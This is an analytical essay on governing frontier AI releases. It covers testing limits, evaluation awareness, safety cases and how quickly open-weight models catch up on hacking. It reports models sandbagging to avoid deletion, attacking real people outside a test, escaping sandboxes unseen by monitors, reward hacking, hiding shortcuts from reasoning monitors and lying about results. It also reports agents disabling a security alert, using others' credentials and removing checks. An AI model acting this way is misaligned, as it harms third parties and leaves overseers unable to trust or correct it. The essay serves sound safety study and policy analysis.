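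Anthropic responded on the day of the order by repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei's proposal limits this power to the four named dangers and calls for protection against political favouritism. This convincingly answers the complaint about June, since nearly everything that went wrong then came from improvising. It is less convincing as a guarantee of fair treatment, because a government that wants to punish a company can also misapply a written test.

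On 9 September, organisations that seldom agree, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the testing framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some details might have to stay confidential but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Officials can reasonably hide a working attack, or a test that developers could train their models to pass, but it is much harder to justify hiding which models need a review or what happens when one fails. Just Security added that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no tool except private, one-off orders.

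Brivael Le Pogam's objection would apply to a public process too. According to Freedom Bunker, he called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, since Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The FAA, for example, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing itself before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei's proposals offer some protection, because evaluators, states and courts could all act if a federal agency was too lenient with a company. A threshold based on computing power would also spare small firms that build products on other companies' models, but it would still cover newcomers trying to train a frontier model, who would have fewer lawyers than Google to help them comply.

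Government can also be slow. Amodei concedes that Congress can take several years to act, and thinks even the early steps of 2026 came at least a year late. The existing agency, CAISI, is also weak. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which uses the centre's new name, reports that it has $10 million a year and no permanent head. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its regular safety assessments. Without enough staff to test models, an agency in that state could hold up a safe one or clear a dangerous one.

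Governments can act quickly. The Commerce Department pulled Fable 5 three days after its launch. But it had no quick way to establish whether the danger was real, and doing so took more than two weeks. Supporters of a public authority can answer that money, technical staff and early access would shorten that time, and that Congress could write the basic powers into law once and let an agency update the tests.

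Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently, wants to outlaw systems too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz supports the plan's direction but notes that the major companies already test their models and bring in outside testers. Making such testing compulsory would change little unless a bad result had consequences. The power to block is therefore the most important part of the plan and the one that most needs a definition of unacceptable risk.

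It is also the hardest part to pass. Emil Michael, vice chair of the government's AI task force, warned in November that Congress might write rules that "kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. But four in five Americans favour keeping AI safety rules even if they slow development, Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections, and some Republican senators also want to act. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin expects they could reach only with difficulty or by weakening the rules.

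## Whether testing can show that a model is safe to release

An authority that can block models needs evidence to decide which ones to block, and most of that evidence comes from tests. The other policies rely on tests too. A company that reserves a model for vetted defenders first has to find out that the model is unusually good at hacking. A company that sells a model to everybody has to know that its safeguards work. People who want a model withheld until its developer can control it have to say what would count as proof of control. Tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because one successful attack can reveal a danger but no number of harmless runs can rule one out.

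### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Before a release, testers try to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses these separately. Suppose a bank wants to use a new coding agent. A test of ability shows whether the agent could break into the payment system if it tried. A test of tendency shows whether it would do so unasked, perhaps because a task was going badly. A test of safeguards shows whether a criminal could persuade it to break in.

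A lack of ability is the easiest thing to establish, because testers can give the model every advantage. They can turn off its refusals, give it good tools and plenty of time, or retrain it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the model still fails, it probably can't do the task for a criminal either.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested ability in this way with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the network, and a model solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta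 Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the test doesn't show that they could defeat a well-staffed company. But AISI also called its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or a human partner might have improved the models' performance. Even a test of ability can miss something if a model hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

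A test of ability also needs a pass mark. In an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants told Anthropic that they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold, but wanted to know what score would have counted as reaching it.

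Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than a lack of dangerous abilities, because behaviour depends on circumstances. An agent may behave well in thousands of office tasks and then steal a password the first time it needs one it doesn't have. The model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

Safeguards are hard to test because attackers adapt. Testers usually have a few weeks, but attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, and they can share what works. Fable 5's safeguards had held up well in testing before Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the June order.

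How safe a model appears also depends on the test. Anthropic warned in November that people often extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Counting refusals can also mislead, because a model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score but fails to help a user in crisis.

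### What a clean record allows

If a model completes 3,000 independent test tasks without a serious failure, that record is still reasonably compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 1,000. A model that failed that often would have about a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 tasks without a failure. More generally, a model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

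| Tasks without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Testers would need three million tasks without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in a million. At $168 each, the cost of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those tasks would cost about $500 million.

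The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If testers run each of 25 scenarios 120 times, they get 3,000 results but cover only 25 situations. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones and the model passed every test, it could still fail in about 12% of real situations.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that can tell tests from real work breaks that assumption, because a clean record mainly shows how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Three million tests that the model recognises reveal little more about its behaviour in real use than three thousand do.

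### When a model suspects a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested evaluation awareness. In one AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model didn't necessarily conclude that it was, and the figure comes from a single test. But an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already identified evaluations correctly 80% of the time in AISI's testing, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, IAPS reported. Testers who looked only for explicit mentions of testing would therefore have missed most of this awareness.

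Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored how much awareness had shaped the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Someone deciding on a release most needs to know whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much, but Anthropic didn't estimate either.

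In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose such a model passes 3,000 tests but has this suspicion in 96% of them. Only the other 120 tests are evidence of how it behaves in uses where it suspects nothing, and passing them is consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 40. That would be 25,000 failures in a million such uses, compared with the original bound of 1,000. Real models probably don't behave this neatly, but the original bound is valid only if suspicion makes no difference.

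At least one recent model seems to behave much better when told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used only one environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative. It agrees with an earlier finding by Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

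Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, as AISI found when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in July. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one incident, it attempted a supply-chain attack on people unconnected to the test.

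Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its arguments were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The belief that its targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks, and may have been partly an excuse. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

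Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is in a simulation, because it might have acted differently otherwise.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, as OpenAI intends to do. They can also reduce the activity inside the model that is associated with being tested, then see whether its behaviour changes. According to Apollo Research (2026), Anthropic tested Mythos Preview this way. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack, and its effectiveness depends on how well researchers can identify the relevant activity.

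### Low scores for bad behaviour

To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic weakened the sandbox, or closed environment, around the model and counted how often it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but also noted that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

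The improvement since Mythos 5 is so large that the training probably changed something. It may have made the model respect limits, or taught it to recognise this kind of test and behave well in it. The percentages alone can't show which happened.

AISI tested whether models could escape a sandbox when researchers told them to try. A monitoring program checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the simulated sandbox with the weakest protection, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, 凤凰网科技 reported. The rate for earlier models was below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

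Anthropic's 3.1% therefore measures Mythos 5.2's tendency to leave the sandbox when nobody asked it to, which was low, while AISI's 45% measures its ability to leave unnoticed, which had greatly improved. If Anthropic is wrong about the tendency, monitors of this kind will provide less protection than they did with earlier models.

Scores for cheating also depend heavily on the test. The security startup Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 scenarios and counted how often they exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reported rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time.

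On a benchmark that peralice helped to build, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The two models tied on Gray Swan's tests, where Opus 5.5's rate was about a seventh as high. Another reason to give little weight to the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is that a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is much too large for one scenario to explain.

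Cheating is also hard to count. peralice at first suspected that the automatic graders had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but found on a closer look that the model had lied about the numbers in its code. AISI treats the cheating rates in its evaluations as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

A measurement can improve without the behaviour improving. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google explained that it had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts during training. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who looked for shortcuts only in the reasoning would have concluded that the model had become much more honest, when it had partly learned not to mention them. Google gives this as an example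 of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Avoiding such penalties may not keep reasoning readable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Being able to do more unwritten reasoning also lets a model plan more without leaving evidence. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where a model needs long reasoning to misbehave, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

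### Fixed tests, observation and adversarial audits

No single method covers these gaps, so OpenAI combines three, as it explained on 3 December 2026. It runs fixed tests, observes models during training and use, and has AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour, a method it calls adversarial auditing.

Fixed tests help developers compare one model with the next and check that a correction worked. OpenAI also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's standard on such tests. But a developer has to discover a new fault some other way before it can write a test for it.

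Observing a model in use can reveal faults nobody expected. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説* reports that a user inside OpenAI told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent also applied this instruction to notifications from the monitoring system and disabled a security alert. A tester probably wouldn't have thought of that case. Observation also shows roughly how often a fault occurs in real work, but by then the model is already doing that work. OpenAI can get some of this evidence earlier by running a new model on anonymised real conversations, though this can't show how the model would handle a kind of request that no user has made yet.

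Adversarial audits search more actively for faults. OpenAI's auditing agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were holding up the work, and invented substitute data without telling the user. These findings show that the faults exist, but not how common they are in real use. The results also depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, as РБК-Україна noted, so an audit may find nothing only because these were inadequate.

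The methods work best together. If an audit finds that a model invented data, OpenAI can write a fixed test for that behavior and search its records to estimate how often it happens. The combination is weakest against a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being watched, since such a model might pass the tests and audits and also behave well at work as long as it thought it was being watched there.

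### Why METR accepted a low risk without ruling out misalignment

In August 2026 Anthropic tried to put all its evidence about misalignment together in its *Risk Report* (2026), which concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page report, points out that Anthropic had previously rated the risk "very low".

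In October, evaluators at METR reviewed this conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

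They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The two judgements are compatible. A misaligned model may be unable to cause a catastrophe because it can't plan for long enough, hide well enough or recover when people interfere. But this is no reason to trust a more capable model, and Mythos 5.2 is already better than earlier models at escaping a sandbox unnoticed. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 was still low, so the conclusion may still hold.

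### Safety cases

Anthropic's risk report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The idea comes from industries such as energy and aviation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants safety cases for models as capable as Mythos.

A safety case for a coding agent might start from the claim that the agent is very unlikely to sabotage its owner's software. The developer could support this with three narrower claims: the agent lacks the skill to hide sabotage from reviewers, it shows no inclination to try, and monitors would catch any sabotage. Under each claim, the developer lists its evidence and assumptions. A system card may contain the same test results, but in a safety case the developer also has to explain why those results justify the release.

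In its August report, Anthropic bases its argument on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of these models, and its alignment tests. From two of the four, it concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic then argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm if some of this were wrong.

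The main advantage of this structure is that it makes an argument easier to attack. Anthropic's first attempt, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk and was published with a review by METR. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument didn't adequately support that conclusion. METR's review of the August version, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that this risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

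Safety cases can fail when several claims depend on the same assumption. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong and are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, but if both rely on tests that the model can recognise, both may be wrong up to 10% of the time. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the limitations of its report, and says it may be more common than the company believes. Evaluation awareness could affect both Anthropic's alignment tests and its estimate of the models' covert abilities.

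Anthropic also claims to have considered enough ways for things to go wrong, but no test can confirm that. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests in the summer might have relied on the test environment being sealed, and every conclusion that depended on this would have failed when the models got out. Developers can also be wrong about their safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it raised its assessment of one chemical and biological risk as a result. ARI warns that safety cases can't control the spread of dangerous abilities through published research, which no single developer's release decision can stop.

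OpenAI is having outsiders test some of the claims behind its safety cases. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining four claims about whether models could secretly work against the company, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. AISI's findings cast the most doubt on the claim about detection, since models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI may also have a stronger model by the time Apollo finishes, and the company warns that the evidence for trusting one generation may not be enough for the next.

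## How much time a restriction buys

Holding back a model that is too dangerous to release protects people only for a while, because other companies are building similar models. For a model that is good at hacking, the useful period starts when defenders get access and ends when attackers can get something equally good without effective safeguards.

### How soon other models matched Mythos Preview

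Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking. AISI had run both models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had completed it. On separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These differences are too small to show that either model is better, so Anthropic's lead on these tests lasted about three weeks.

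The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, like Anthropic's researchers, sees hacking skill as a by-product of general progress. If so, any company that builds a better coding model will probably also get a better hacking model, even if it doesn't want one.

A rival's closed model doesn't completely end the period in which a restriction is useful, because the rival can still block requests and close accounts. Downloadable weights remove those controls. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3 completed The Last Ones, a multi-step test, in one of ten runs, The Decoder reported. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Moonshot published the weights later that month, about 16 weeks after the Mythos announcement.

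K3 was much further behind at building exploits. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into attacks, it scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, scored 74.7% in Moonshot's own testing. If the scores are comparable, a downloadable model nearly matched the leading US models' July average less than four months after the K3 assessment.

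The Last Ones has no human defenders or security software, so a model that completes it might still fail against a well-protected bank. The results are better evidence of when models caught up with one another than of what they could do to a real target.

### How far open-weight models trail

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Most published measurements of the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, give a shorter lag.

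The most relevant study for hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and compared each open model with an earlier closed model that had scored similarly. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI gave the longer attacks less weight because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

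Other researchers compared the general ability of open and closed models. The research group Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that models could complete. HeadTopics reported that the engineer Sebastian Raschka used one fixed version of an index to find the first closed model that scored as high as an open model, then counted the days between their releases. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

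| Measurement | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Mostly 2–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

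The last two rows may explain part of the disagreement with Amodei. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, which makes it look closer to the leaders than it is. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, partly because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Amodei may also be counting from the date a company first had a model, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview at least six weeks before it was announced.

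In Raschka's figures, the lag of open models behind closed ones depends heavily on when it is measured. Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December no open model had beaten K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured on the day an open model is released will therefore grow until a better one is released.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind about 36% as long. Mowshowitz wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors, but that "the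 months are denser now".

Like K3.1 Pro, K3 is too large for most people to run themselves, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the top score. A criminal working alone may therefore be much further behind than a government. But anyone who can find a willing host can rent a large model cheaply. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.

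A restriction may even lengthen the lag. Developers sometimes train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude explains part of K3's ability. The White House claims that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Fable, but Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* reports that some experts doubt this. If Moonshot did distill Fable, Fable's safeguards would have kept most answers about hacking out of K3's training data. That would fit K3's weak results on exploits, although other explanations are possible.

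### Finding Mythos's flaws with smaller models

Some researchers thought Anthropic had less of a lead to protect than it suggested. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small, cheap models on some of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. All eight models, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 17 years and let an attacker take over a machine remotely. Fort has a commercial interest in the question because he works at AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws.

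Fort acknowledged that he had made the job much easier. He gave the models the faulty function on its own, explained what it did and which value came from the network, and asked them to check it for vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had found the flaw in the full code, and a large program can have hundreds of thousands of files. Fort's test measured whether a model could recognise a flaw when given the right few lines, but not whether it would have found those lines itself.

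The models did worse on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Only one of the eight fully explained it, and another described the code as robust. Many also reported flaws that weren't there. After a reader raised this problem, Fort ran six models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD function, and they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. A model with that error rate would overwhelm maintainers with false reports if it scanned a whole operating system.

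Besides recognising the FreeBSD flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an attack that exploited it. The attack needed over 1,000 bytes, but the flaw allowed only about 304 to be sent at a time, so the model split the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed splitting it, though several suggested other ways round the limit, which Fort did not test.

In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critic objected that Fort had tested models on snippets of code with hints. Fort replied that the critic was confusing these small experiments with AISLE's full system, which had found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software such as OpenSSL and curl. AISLE's experts built that system and used many models in it, including Anthropic's. Its results show that a skilled team could already do much of what Mythos does, but not that an unskilled attacker could do it with a small model.

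The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that a second group, which reproduced some of Anthropic's findings, also did not rule out that Mythos was better at building working attacks. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public therefore probably made little difference to expert teams that already had good tools, but more to people without training, for whom the model could do the whole job.

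### What defenders can do in 12 or 26 weeks

How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders work. As an invented example, suppose some widely used software has 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fix 5% of the remaining ones each week. After *t* weeks, 1,000 × 0.95^*t* flaws are left, so defenders have fixed about 46% of the original flaws after 12 weeks and about 74% after 26. Each week helps less than the one before because defenders fix the same share of a smaller number of flaws.

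In practice, programmers keep adding flaws as they write new code. If they add 20 a week, the total can never fall below 400, because at that point defenders fix 20 a week. If they add 50, the total stays at 1,000 however long the restriction lasts.

Users must also install each repair. If that takes eight weeks, only repairs from the first four weeks protect anyone by week 12.

| Invented case, starting from 1,000 flaws | Still exploitable after 12 weeks | After 26 weeks |
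|---|---|---|
| Defenders fix 5% a week | 540 | 264 |
| Programmers also add 20 flaws a week | 724 | 558 |
| No new flaws, but users install repairs after eight weeks | 815 | 397 |
| New flaws and slow installation | 1,049 | 798 |

In the last case, users are slightly worse off after 12 weeks than at the start, even though defenders have worked the whole time.

A rate of 5% a week is also optimistic for much open-source software. Maintainers had patched about 6% of the flaws reported under Project Glasswing after six weeks, or roughly 1% a week, though they had received many of the reports only recently. At 1% a week, maintainers would fix 11% of the flaws in 12 weeks and 23% in 26 weeks. A rate of 5% may be too low for companies that can quickly fix and update their own software, as Mozilla did with Firefox.

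The danger from the remaining flaws depends partly on how many an attack needs. An attacker who needs only one can still choose from 540. But some attacks combine several, such as one of Anthropic's examples, which used four browser flaws together. If defenders have fixed 46% of flaws at random, there is only about a 9% chance that all four flaws in any particular set remain unfixed. Defenders can reduce the danger further by fixing the most dangerous flaws first.

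Repairs can also help attackers, because when an open-source project publishes one, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, often before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Producing repairs faster is therefore much more useful if updates reach users quickly.

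Besides patching, defenders can use the time to replace old equipment or separate a hospital's networks, which protects against many flaws at once, including those nobody has found. AISI pointed to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to improve basic security and use AI for defence. Semafor's columnist argued that banning open models would be futile, and that governments should prepare for a world where anyone can download a powerful model without safeguards.

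### Marginal risk as a rule for release

Once a rival has caught up, a company can argue from marginal risk that holding its own model back no longer helps. If criminals can download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one deprives ordinary users of it and protects almost nobody. Anthropic made a similar argument in June about the jailbreak of Fable 5.

Several companies' safety frameworks allow their safeguards to depend on what rivals do, according to a survey by the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival has released a comparable system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then announce the change and keep stronger safeguards than the rival. The version of Anthropic's policy that the Forum surveyed allowed the company to reconsider its safeguards even if a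 rival was only about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google says its use of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them.

Another invented example shows how far the "risk creep" that the Forum warns about could go. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1%, and that developers consider a release acceptable if it raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. The first release raises it to 1.1%, which seems tolerable. After 24 such releases the risk is about 9.8% (1% × 1.1^24), almost ten times the original, even though every developer has followed the rule.

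Developers could prevent this by also agreeing to limit total risk to twice the original level. They would then have to stop before the eighth release. But the eighth developer would be unable to release its product even though it would add no more risk than each of the first seven did, and it would have good reason to ignore the limit if it expected another developer to do so.

The result also depends on which alternatives a company counts. Moonshot aims not to extend the frontier of cyber capabilities with open weights, which means comparing its models with closed ones, whose safeguards block most attackers. An open model can be weaker than all of those closed models and still give criminals far more capability than they had before. A fair comparison would use what attackers can actually get and account for the effort of getting past any safeguards.

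### One mistaken developer is enough

A single developer can make a release that nobody can undo. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several people can each take an action alone, and each judges separately whether it would do good, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. So the action happens more often than it should, even if all of them are careful and mean well.

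Suppose five developers each have a model that would be unsafe to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%. With ten developers it is about 65%. To keep the overall chance at 10%, each of five developers would have to cut its error rate to about 2%, and each of ten to about 1%.

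This calculation depends most on the assumption that developers make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same test and always made the same mistake, the chance would be 10% however many developers there were. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they share many methods but have different staff, pressures and attitudes to risk. The calculation also assumes that one release does all the harm. This is nearly true for published weights, but a company that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a model when it discovers its mistake.

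A marginal-risk rule can make the problem worse. Once one developer has wrongly published a dangerous model, the others can justify releasing theirs by correctly saying that doing so would add little risk.

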